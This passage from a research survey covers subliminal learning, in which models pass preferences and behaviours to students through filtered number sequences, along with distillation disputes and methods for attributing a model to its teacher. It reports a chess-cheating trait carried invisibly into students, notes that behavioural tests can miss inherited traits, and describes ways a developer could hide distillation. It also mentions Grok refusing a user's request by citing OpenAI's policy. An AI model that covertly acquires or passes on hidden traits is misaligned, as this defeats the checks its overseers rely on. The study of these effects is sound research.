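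These findings may be compatible, because the second study measured variety within one model rather than agreement between models. Suppose two base models each compare time to a river in 40% of their answers and otherwise never choose the same image. They will agree 16% of the time. If post-training makes each model favour its most common answer more strongly, raising the river's share to 90%, they will agree 81% of the time. Post-training would then have increased agreement by strengthening a preference that both models acquired in pretraining.

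Shared mistakes could arise in the same way from misconceptions in human writing. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four language models about features of 300 writing systems. The models' error rates deviated in nearly the same pattern relative to how common each feature is, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. These correlations may be based on as few as ten features, because the 12,000 answers amount to ten per writing system for each model. Still, a bias in what people have written about writing systems could affect all four models without any exchange of outputs.

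Synthetic data is harder to rule out. Chatbots fine-tuned heavily on a competitor's answers would probably have acquired the competitor's style too, as Llama and Gemma did. The chatbots' distinct styles are some evidence against such fine-tuning, but developers could rewrite the answers first or train the model further on their own examples. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the classifier's training, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, but it could only assign answers to the models included in its training.

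Older models could help show whether a shared error comes from human writing or synthetic data. A model trained only on text from before chatbots became common can't have learned an error from chatbot answers. If it makes the same mistakes as current models, human writing is enough to explain them. If a mistake appears only in later models and has no human source, synthetic data becomes a much more likely explanation.

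## Hidden traits passed on through generated data

Synthetic data can also pass on traits that its text doesn't appear to contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this subliminal learning, in work that first circulated in 2025 and appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In their best-known example, a system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls, and the researchers then ask it to continue lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the request contains 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the reply begins with 654, 823 and 571. A filter removes any reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. The student, a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt, trains on thousands of the remaining requests and replies. Afterwards it names the owl as its favourite animal far more often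 than before. Feng and colleagues also used cats, and one student trained on 25,800 sequences named the cat in 87% of its answers.

Generated data can also pass on traits other than a preference for an animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher model to cheat at chess, then trained student models on its number sequences, including the probabilities it gave to the most likely tokens. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model without this training.

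A trait can also survive several rounds of training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes chains of ten students. Each student was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained on numbers its predecessor generated. When asked to choose an animal, the first teachers mentioned owls every time, their students 55.6% of the time and the tenth generation 21.1% of the time. The trait might fade faster in other chains, because the researchers chose two of the three chains after unusually many of the teachers' replies passed the filter. Without the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its activations were still shifted in the owl direction.

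A behavioural test can therefore miss an inherited trait or check for the wrong one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that a teacher that preferred emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of 900 cases, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own.

### A possible test of shared ancestry

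In the original study, transfer seemed to need a common base model. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Vo and colleagues describe the condition a little more loosely, saying that the two models had to share a base or be "behaviorally matched". If the condition held, anyone allowed to fine-tune two models could test whether they were related by giving one a preference, training the other on numbers the first generates, and checking whether the preference appears.

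There was also a theoretical reason to expect this. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it: under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in the model's outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J d. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by

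step = η JᵀJ d

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

d · step = η ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the training inputs are about.

In a simple example, a teacher and a student start with the same two weights. Their number output is 2w₁ + w₂, and their preference for owls is w₁ + 3w₂. The teacher's training raises both weights by 1, so its number output rises by 3. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, training the student only on the teacher's number output raises its weights by 0.6 and 0.3, which raises its preference for owls by 1.5. If another model has the same number output but its preference for owls is w₁ − 3w₂, the same training lowers that preference by 0.3. Training on the teacher's numbers therefore may not pass on the preference to a student that doesn't share the teacher's weights.

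Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image network, and Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using the first ten. A student with the same starting weights then trains only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It learns to classify handwritten digits without training on any images of them.

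### The steering-vector account

This argument doesn't identify what the student learns. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that it is mostly a single direction in the activations, the kind of steering vector that researchers have moved between models. They computed one vector for the teacher and one for the student, using number requests in both cases:

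v_teacher = (average activation with the trait prompt) − (average activation with a neutral prompt)

v_student = (average activation of the trained student) − (average activation of the original model)

The student's shift in activations grew more similar to v_teacher as training went on. In students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

Interventions suggest that both v_teacher and v_student play a causal role. When the researchers cancelled v_teacher while the teacher was writing its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they removed the system prompt and added v_teacher instead, the numbers still passed the trait on. In a trained student, resetting the activations along v_student to the original model's values removed more than half of the trait.

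On this account, the owl direction also slightly changes which numbers the model favours, in a way that depends on that model's weights. A student can predict the teacher's numbers better by acquiring the direction, and it acquires the preference as a result. A different model's owl direction affects numbers differently, so acquiring it would not help much in predicting the first model's sequences.

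Blank and colleagues tested this explanation of weak transfer with Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B. They steered each model with its own vector for a trait and measured whether this helped it predict text from a teacher with that trait:

relative improvement = (loss without steering − loss with steering) / (loss without steering)

The loss here is the average negative log-probability per token. Across ten traits, steering improved predictions most reliably when the same model had written the text. Steering OLMo made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. The test is indirect, since neither model was trained on the other's numbers. Weak transfer is also still possible, because the side effects in two models could partly overlap.

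The account has limits even within one model. Blank and colleagues found that four animals for which steering had no effect on Qwen2.5 7B, including frogs and rabbits, also did not transfer through numbers, but Feng and colleagues later got strong transfer for both in the same model by tuning the training settings. Some students also learn more than a single vector can supply. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network from four whole numbers, and a student picked up part of this skill from unrelated text. A steering vector optimised for the task matched the student on whole-number inputs, explaining 39% of the variation in the outputs compared with the student's 38%, but on inputs halfway between whole numbers it explained 11% compared with the student's 29%.

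### Released models with the wrong starting weights

Two models from different companies differ in many ways, so it was unclear from the failed transfer between GPT-4.1 and Qwen which difference mattered. Tang and colleagues wanted to separately vary the initial weights, the order of the data, the training text, the size and the architecture. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million weights, and with PolyPythia, a public set of repeat training runs of the same model.

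Three of the PolyPythia models were supposed to have the original Pythia's data order but different initial weights. Their first saved checkpoints did have different weights, but by the second checkpoint the weights were identical to the original's, apparently because something had reset them. The finished models also show that all three were trained from the original's starting weights. A model's vocabulary table contains some padding rows that no training text uses, so training shrinks them without changing their direction. In all three models, these rows pointed in the same direction as the original's starting rows, with a cosine similarity above 0.99999999. A researcher who used these models as examples of independent initial weights would have had the wrong baseline, so Tang and colleagues trained two replacements whose initial weights did differ.

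Preferences transferred much more weakly among these models, and between them and the original, than within the original model, so testing for that transfer would have been a poor way to discover the error. Leftover optimiser settings from the discarded weights had disturbed the first training steps, and the models had then diverged.

### Transfer between separately trained models

In the main experiments, the teachers learned to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, and then wrote number sequences. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered sequences, and its control trained the same way on numbers from the unmodified model. Tang and colleagues measured how likely each student was to complete new sentences with the teacher's animal. They tried many training settings for every pair of models and counted the students whose probability exceeded the highest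 control's for that pair.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Limit expected by chance | Median gain of those students (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 4% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 3% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 4% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
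| Both different | 19% | 2% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo** | | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 6% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same initial weights, different text | 37% | 5% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different initial weights, same text | 48% | 6% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 5% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Other pairs** | | | | |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 4% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 4% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

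Gains are in percentage points of probability over the matching control. To set the chance limit, the researchers shuffled which runs counted as controls and took the share that 95% of the shuffles did not exceed. The share in every row is well above this limit, so none of these shared properties is necessary for transfer. However, the typical gain between different models is small, and the medians include only students that beat every control.

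Sharing initial weights clearly strengthened transfer between Pythia models. When their initial weights differed, seeing the data in the same order made little difference to transfer. Among OLMo models, the differences between those that shared only initial weights, only text or neither were not statistically significant. All the Pythia models learned from one collection of text, so only the OLMo runs and the pairs across the two families test the effect of different text. Even those collections may overlap, because they draw on web crawls.

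Models in the "same model" rows share more than their starting weights. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with the original's initial weights, data order and version of the training software, but on different hardware. Transfer between the retrained model and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders. As in Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, copying the finished weights seems to make two models much more alike than repeating the training does.

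How the numbers pass on a preference also seems to vary between model families. The researchers took sequences written by the unmodified model and replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how often the teacher with the preference began its replies with each number. The new sequences reflected only these frequencies, not the order of the teacher's numbers. They produced 40% to 92% as much transfer as the teacher's own sequences within Pythia models, but 5% to 36% as much within OLMo models. An unrelated model might pick up a simple bias towards certain numbers more easily than a complicated pattern, but this experiment covered only teachers and students built on the same model.

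### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

In a second set of experiments, the student wrote the text itself by continuing ordinary passages, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. A filter removed continuations that mentioned the target animal. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 and Pythia with another company's OLMo.

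A shared base model gave no consistent advantage here. In 13 of the 30 pairings, the student acquired more of the preference from an outside model than from a teacher built on its own base. Two of the Pythia models ended up with a preference about 30 points higher when OLMo taught them than when the teacher shared their base. Stronger preferences in the outside teachers don't fully explain this, because in five of the 13 pairings the outside teacher's preference was weaker.

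Much of this transfer may be visible in the teacher's probabilities, which can favor the word "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. Tang and colleagues tested a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. When they removed animal names from the comparison, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from Pythia-160M to the 410-million-weight version. A company that trains on a competitor's chatbot usually gets only the text, so the experiments with number sequences are closer to that case.

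### Good senders and poor receivers

Traits often transfer more strongly in one direction than the other, even between models with shared ancestry. In the experiments with probabilities, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. In the experiments with number sequences, one retrained copy of Pythia-160M strongly passed a preference for dogs to the original and to another copy but acquired little from either.

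To investigate, Tang and colleagues used checkpoints saved during one model's pretraining as teachers and students for each other. A simple product described the results well:

transfer ≈ (teacher's strength as a sender) × (student's strength as a receiver)

It explained 85% to 97% of the variation among Pythia checkpoints. The two strengths also developed at different times. In the experiments with probabilities, a checkpoint from step 2,000 could pass a preference to later checkpoints but acquired almost no preference from them.

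The researchers suggest, only as a candidate explanation, that the same product holds between models. This would account for the lopsided results. Suppose model X has a strength of 0.9 as a sender and 0.2 as a receiver, while an unrelated model Y has 0.3 and 0.8. Transfer is then 0.72 from X to Y and 0.06 from Y to X. Transfer from X to a copy of itself is 0.18, a quarter of the transfer from X to Y. A failed test in one direction may therefore mean only that the student is a poor receiver.

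These results come mostly from very small models without chat training, and the traits were preferences for animals, trees and colours. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often appeared only after the student had trained on the same numbers many times, which also made it worse at ordinary text. That damage doesn't explain the effect, because transfer was detectable much earlier and OLMo students showed it with hardly any damage. The size of the effect could still be quite different in a normal distillation run.

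### Larger models from different companies

Feng and colleagues trained two larger chat models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same million number sequences, which Qwen had written under a prompt to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one run, but a smaller experiment with two runs per student showed the same gap. The models differ in tokeniser, training data and architecture as well as weights, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

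Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer between models from different companies when the trait was a skill. They trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student built on the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on the unmodified Qwen model's answers. Nemotron could learn the task, since it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting. But the researchers tested only one cross-company pair, with about a hundredth as many examples as the Llama student received, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

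Traits cross between companies' models more readily through ordinary prose. Draganov and colleagues reported such transfer after filtering out every reference to the trait, but the filter may have missed some clues. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 examples from a teacher that favoured Catholicism. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with a different judge model, the students named Catholicism about half as often. Any model that understands English can learn from clues like these, so this kind of transfer doesn't require a common ancestor.

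### Transfer as evidence of a common base

Transfer no longer proves that two models have a common base, but it can still make one more likely. In the Pythia number experiments, a student built on the teacher's own base model was about 5.2 times as likely to beat every control as a student that shared neither initial weights nor data order with the teacher. That ratio would raise a prior probability of 0.3 for a common base to 0.69. In the OLMo experiments, the ratio was about 2.4, which would raise the same prior to 0.50.

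A large gain looks much more informative. About 48% of the same-model Pythia students beat every control and gained at least 35 points, while fewer than 1% of the students that shared neither property did, which would give a likelihood ratio of over 50. But the figure of under 1% comes from nearly 27,000 runs among only four models, and one of those runs gained 61 points. With other models, a few unusually good senders or receivers could make large gains common.

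To use the ratio, the investigator must also know how much transfer to expect from a related pair, which depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues' student had the same base as its teacher. When they trained it on 25,800 sequences through a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that can change the model in only a few directions, it named the cat 87% of the time. When they instead updated all the weights on the same sequences, it did so only 3% of the time. A result of a few percent, like Llama's, could therefore come from either a related or an unrelated model. When the student learned from probabilities, even the ranking was unreliable, because an outside teacher often passed on more of the trait than a teacher from the student's own base.

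So strong transfer is suggestive at most. For stronger evidence, an investigator would have to train the same student by the same method on numbers generated by several teachers of known descent. The investigator would also have to check those teachers' weights before relying on their labels, as the PolyPythia models show.

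## Models trained on other models' outputs

Testing whether models share ancestry requires comparison models whose ancestry is known. These are hard to find because developers now routinely train one model on data that another model wrote, filtered or graded. Some developers document this practice, and some accuse competitors of concealing it.

### Ancestry that developers disclose

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traces the origins of four models whose developers publish unusually detailed records: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the nonprofit institute Ai2, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. A system of AI agents reads a model's official papers, documentation and code, lists the models and datasets used to build it, and then repeats the search for each item. A separate AI model then checks every link against the cited sources.

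They found 1,060 dependencies in this way, in chains of up to eight steps for Olmo 3 and two for DR Tulu. A dependency can be a model or a dataset, even one that only guided the developers' decisions, for example as a benchmark.

A wider count, which adds links found while tracing other models, comes to 1,654 links. In only 28 of these did one model start from another's weights, while in 350 a model (or occasionally a dataset) helped generate, filter or rewrite training data. A search for copied weights would therefore miss most of the ways these models depend on others.

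According to the main text of DR Tulu's paper, OpenAI's models generated its training data. The appendix also mentions records from ScholarQA, Ai2's tool for answering questions from scientific papers. ScholarQA's code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, so DR Tulu probably learned from Claude too, although the main text doesn't mention this.

SmolLM3 has a less direct link to Llama. It trained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. The classifier that selected those pages was trained on Llama 3 70B's ratings of how educational various pages were. Llama therefore influenced which pages SmolLM3 trained on, but did not write them. This kind of influence would be very hard to detect from SmolLM3's answers.

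A few model families contributed to many other models and datasets. Counting only direct training-side links, Qwen contributed to 167, Llama to 157, DeepSeek to 81 and GPT-4 to 65. Models from two companies that never used each other's models can easily share an ancestor, and the original developers were unaware of some of the links. A researcher who picks control models because no paper connects them to the tested pair may pick models that are distantly related to it. These controls would then agree more than unrelated models would, making a real link harder to detect.

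Adhikesaven and colleagues stress that their count is a lower bound, because they could find only what developers had disclosed. The count is also weak evidence of how common such links are among commercial models, whose developers publish much less.

### Allegations of undisclosed distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs.

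In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. It names the three companies that Anthropic accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It states that DeepSeek used large-scale distillation to train its V3 and R1 models, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of the companies' activities.

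Anthropic also says that these companies' rapid advances owe a good deal to capabilities extracted from American models, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation makes development much faster and cheaper. DeepSeek had already addressed part of the accusation in 2025. The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* attributes any answers from OpenAI's models in the pretraining data to ordinary web pages, but that explanation doesn't cover later stages of training.

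Both Anthropic and the US agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, and Nvidia and Ai2 openly train on other companies' outputs. The dispute is mostly about whether the accused companies broke the terms of service and got around regional restrictions.

Anthropic's evidence comes from account and network records rather than the behaviour of the suspected student models. Anthropic cites internet addresses, payment methods and details of requests that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such records can identify who sent the requests, but not how the companies used the replies. The MiniMax case comes closest to linking the requests to training. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic published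 totals and descriptions rather than the records themselves, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

If the accusations are right, they support the GDELT Project's general suspicion that companies train on competitors' models, but not its explanation of the 2023 suffix attacks. Those attacks transferred between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and none of the accusations is about those three companies training on one another's models. If MiniMax and Moonshot both learned from Claude, their models could share weaknesses without either company having used the other's outputs. Jailbreaks might also transfer better between their models and Claude, as in Angell and colleagues' distillation experiment.

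### Asking a model what it is

The simplest way to look for signs that a model was trained on another model's outputs is to ask for its name. In December 2023, xAI's chatbot Grok refused a user's request, saying it would violate OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that the company had accidentally included some in Grok's training data. A year later, TechCrunch reported that DeepSeek-V3 often called itself ChatGPT. In one user's test, it did so in five out of eight replies.

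Web text can lead a model to identify itself as another model, even without deliberate distillation. A base model has no special access to facts about itself. When asked which model it is, it gives high probability to the names that followed such questions in its training data. Since late 2022, people have posted huge numbers of conversations with ChatGPT, many of which mention OpenAI. A new model's own name is rare in its training data because the developer collected most of the text before the model existed. Post-training usually teaches the model its name, but a few examples may not cover every phrasing or language.

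Deliberate distillation and an ordinary web crawl can both lead a model to call itself ChatGPT, so this answer is probably only weak evidence of distillation. Naming a system that hardly appears on the web would be much stronger evidence. Giving the correct name isn't evidence against distillation, because a developer can replace the teacher's name throughout the collected answers or put the right name in the system prompt.

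Other verbal habits are less obvious than a name. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such habits in 200 answers that each of several models gave to mathematics questions. Llama 3.3 70B used numbered step headings in every answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of its answers. A student could pick up these habits, but a developer can suppress them by asking the teacher for a different format.

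### Comparing a student with an earlier checkpoint

Rawat and colleagues' main method uses the probability the student assigns to whole answers. A student trained on a teacher's answers should predict that teacher's other answers better than it did before. But some models write plain, repetitive text that almost any model predicts well, so a high probability alone is not evidence of training. The researchers therefore compare the student with a reference model, ideally a checkpoint of the same model from before the suspected distillation.

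They start with a public set of questions, which need not be the ones used in the distillation, and collect an answer to each from every candidate teacher. They then run each answer through the student and the reference and record the average loss per token, which is lower when a model predicts the answer better. For a question x and a candidate's answer y,

score = loss of reference on y given x − loss of student on y given x

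The candidate with the highest average score is the most likely teacher. They also use a second rule, which ranks each candidate's scores and compares scores of equal rank. The numbers below are invented.

| Candidate | Loss of reference | Loss of student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

A is the likelier teacher because training improved the student's predictions of A's answers much more than its predictions of B's, making the tokens in A's answers about 35% more probable on average. The student still predicts B's answers better, so a comparison of raw losses would favor B, but those answers were already easy for the reference to predict.

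The earlier checkpoint serves as a control model, which comparisons between commercial chatbots usually lack. It has the same architecture, tokeniser and pretraining data as the student, and ideally differs only in the training being studied.

To test the method, Rawat and colleagues distilled four small models from three teachers (Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B) on two sets of questions, using about 1,000 answers per student. They kept the 19 students that had improved at mathematics and added Gemma 3 27B, which had taught none of them, as a fourth candidate teacher. The method picked the right teacher for all 19. Raw likelihood never picked the right teacher for students of Qwen or GPT-OSS. The method still worked when the researchers tested these students with coding questions instead of mathematics.

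Very little training is enough to leave a signal. The researchers saved a checkpoint of one student after every 16 examples and could identify each of the three teachers after 32. The learning rate was almost zero for the first 16 examples, so the signal appeared as soon as training had noticeably changed the model. However, they compared the student with the same model from moments earlier, with no other training in between. Training on a few dozen answers would be far harder to detect in a commercial model that had changed in many other ways since its last public checkpoint.

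The result can also depend on the choice of reference. For a student built from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and trained on GPT-OSS's outputs, the method worked with instruction-tuned references but failed completely with two base models. It also did worse when the researchers gave Llama an unusual prompt to change its style before collecting its answers for training. With Llama's normal answers as the comparison, the method found the teacher for only two of four students, and for three after the researchers added examples of the student's own answers to the candidates' prompts.

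### Real models and hidden reasoning

The method also identified the correct teacher, from ten candidates, for all seven real models tested. DeepSeek had distilled six of these models from R1, and other researchers had trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on R1's answers. The investigators didn't know all the training details, so this test was more realistic than the one with their own student models. But R1 was the correct answer every time, so the result doesn't show how well the method would identify other real teachers.

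The method also depended on the long reasoning that R1 writes before its final answer. When Rawat and colleagues kept only the final answers, the method did not identify R1 for any of the seven models. The students had learned to begin with lengthy reasoning, so a bare answer probably did not resemble what they had trained on. R1's full replies averaged between 3,600 and 5,100 words, depending on the questions, while its final answers averaged under 300.

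This limits the method in the disputes where people would most like to use it. Many commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, or none. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. So a student model may have trained on text that an outside investigator can't collect for comparison.

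### From the likeliest teacher to an accusation

Picking the best of several candidates always produces a name, even if the true teacher isn't among them. Sun and colleagues' classifier had the same problem when it attributed most of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. To decide whether any candidate taught the student, Rawat and colleagues use the gap between the top two:

margin = highest average score − second-highest average score

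In the invented example, the margin is 0.25. The investigator concludes that distillation took place if the margin exceeds a threshold.

The researchers set the threshold using 76 cases, which covered each of the 19 students with each set of questions, both with and without the true teacher among the candidates. The best threshold, 0.067, was right in 85.5% of those cases. When they applied it unchanged to 28 cases from the seven real models, accuracy fell to 53.6%, little better than chance. The margin depended much more on the teacher than on the student, so a threshold that suited one teacher could be badly wrong for another. Accuracy rose to 92.9% when they set the threshold on six of the R1 students and tested it on the seventh, but an investigator can do this only with other known students of the suspected teacher.

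A stricter rule requires the same candidate to rank first on both sets of questions, by a margin significantly above the threshold. This rule detected 13 of the 19 controlled students, but only one of the seven that had learned from Llama, which doesn't write out long reasoning. The researchers then removed the true teacher from the candidates to see how often the rule would select a wrong one. It never did when they had used students of that teacher to set the threshold, but it did for five of the 19 when they had used none.

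With an unfamiliar teacher, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 (13/19 divided by 5/19), which would raise a prior probability of 0.3 to 0.53. With a familiar teacher, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as about 15% (the upper 95% confidence limit), so the ratio might be only 4.7 and the probability 0.67. Neither result alone would justify a public accusation.

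### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three models or families whose teachers are unknown. They call the results preliminary and insufficient for definite conclusions.

The clearest result is for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. With the earlier QwQ-32B-Preview as the reference, DeepSeek-R1 was well ahead of every other candidate on both sets of questions. The dates also fit, since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, two months after the preview and two months before QwQ-32B. Alibaba may therefore have trained QwQ-32B on R1's outputs, or on very similar outputs from another model.

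For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers used DeepSeek-MoE-16B as the reference, and QwQ-32B-Preview and OpenAI's o1 ranked near the top. For GPT-OSS, they had no suitable earlier checkpoint, so they used GPT-2 XL, a far older and smaller OpenAI model. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest, but the researchers consider this result highly uncertain.

The candidates may also have learned from one another. If GPT-OSS and R1 had both learned from o1, for example, GPT-OSS would predict R1's answers well even though neither had trained on the other. The true teacher, o1, could still rank low because OpenAI hides its full reasoning. The method would then identify R1 as the teacher, and a reader might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had distilled a Chinese model.

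A second test looks for a quirk of o1 and its successor o3, which use characters outside the basic English set unusually often. The researchers write o1's answers in two ways, once with the original characters and once with each of these characters replaced by a code. They then subtract the reference's loss from the student's for each version:

gap = relative loss on the coded version − relative loss on the original version

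A model that has learned o1's characters should have a positive gap.

| Model | Reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four students trained on o1 | Same model before training | 0.057 to 0.073 |
| Nine controls from Google and Meta | Earlier model from the same company | −0.073 to 0.037 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.937 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.321 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-2 XL | 0.831 |

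R1's gap looks like strong evidence, but it is about 13 times as large as any gap that training on o1 produced in the controlled students. Heavier training on o1 might explain this. So might the reference, since R1 is vastly larger than DeepSeek-MoE-16B and differs from it in many other ways. GPT-OSS-120B's gap more than doubled when only the reference changed. None of the controls had such a poorly matched reference, so nobody knows how large the gap would be for an unrelated model under the same conditions. Rawat and colleagues regard a large gap as suggestive rather than as confirmation of distillation. (One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped to fund the work and has accused DeepSeek of distillation.)

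### Grammatical patterns

An investigator who can't get a student's probabilities has to work from its text. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) looked at grammar instead of words by labelling each word with its part of speech, so that "the old bridge collapsed" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise five open models by their most common sequences of four parts of speech, and applied it to the outputs of GPT-2 students that had each learned from one of the five.

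The classifier named the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time across seven tasks, compared with 20% for guessing. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures from its table.) Measures of how closely the student's wording matched each teacher's barely beat chance, and the probability each teacher assigned to the student's text was also unreliable. Grammar may carry over better because it depends less on the subject of the answer. The researchers say the practical value of this accuracy is unclear. GPT-2 is also small and old, so students built on it may copy a teacher's habits differently from a modern chatbot that already has its own style.

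### Attribution after further training

Developers seldom release a model straight after distillation. They may fine-tune it again or add reinforcement learning, which could erase the teacher's style. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could identify the teachers of such models using only the text the models produce.

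Like Wadhwa and colleagues, they count grammatical patterns, but they combine each candidate's answers into one profile and drop the patterns that all the candidates use about equally. They then correct for the fact that some models write in a generic style that lies close to everyone else's. For each candidate,

score = average of (student's distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread

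Here each distance is between an answer and the candidate's profile, and the spread is the standard deviation of the other candidates' distances. The method picks the candidate with the lowest score. Suppose the student is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.25 from candidate B. Other models are on average 0.40 from A, with a spread of 0.05, and 0.27 from B, with a spread of 0.04. The scores are −2 for A and −0.5 for B. The student is closer to B than to A, but so are the other models on average, and only its closeness to A is unusual.

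Jang and colleagues tested 12 public models that various groups had developed from two of DeepSeek's R1-distilled models. Ten of the 12 had no further training on R1's answers. The table shows how many of the 12 each method attributed to R1 when choosing among ten candidates, on two sets of mathematics questions and two sets of conversational prompts.

| Method | Mathematics | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
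| Rawat and colleagues, reference from before distillation | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| Rawat and colleagues, reference from after distillation | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |
| Jang and colleagues | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |

The second row shows that if an investigator unknowingly picks a reference that has already learned from the teacher, the comparison measures only the later training and mostly fails to detect the teacher. The poor results on conversation show that a method can seem reliable on some questions and fail on others. Jang and colleagues' own method succeeded on all four sets. It also attributed neither of the two original Qwen base models to R1, so it was not simply attributing every model to R1. But the 12 models descend from only two parents and share one teacher, so they are much less informative than 12 independent cases.

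The researchers also used three teachers to train 19 students on mathematics and 19 on conversation. Their method detected 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the conversation students, and it never accepted a wrong teacher after they removed the right one. In the same mathematics test, Rawat and colleagues' method detected 11 students. It accepted a wrong teacher for three students when the threshold was set using students of the same teachers, and for ten when the teacher was new. The method performed worse here than in its developers' own test.

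Some evidence suggests that the signal lasts with other teachers too. Jang and colleagues followed 13 public models, distilled from five different teachers, through their later training. In every case, the student's text moved towards the teacher's profile during distillation and stayed closer to it than at the start. Because the researchers already knew the teachers, the study doesn't show whether an investigator would have identified the source from the remaining trace.

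Adding other models from the true teacher's family to the candidate list sharply reduced exact attribution, so the method may be better at identifying a family than a particular model. Jang and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning could make an earlier teacher impossible to identify with any method they tested. A negative result therefore doesn't show that a developer never used a competitor's outputs.

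A developer could also try to hide the source by having a second model rewrite the answers before training. Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would then identify the original teacher, the rewriter or neither, and Jang and colleagues leave the same question to future work. Some of the signal might survive, since Sun and colleagues' classifier could usually identify the original chatbot from a paraphrase of its text. But that classifier was tested on the paraphrases themselves, and an investigator would have only the output of a student model trained on them.

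## Statistical tests of whether one model derives from another

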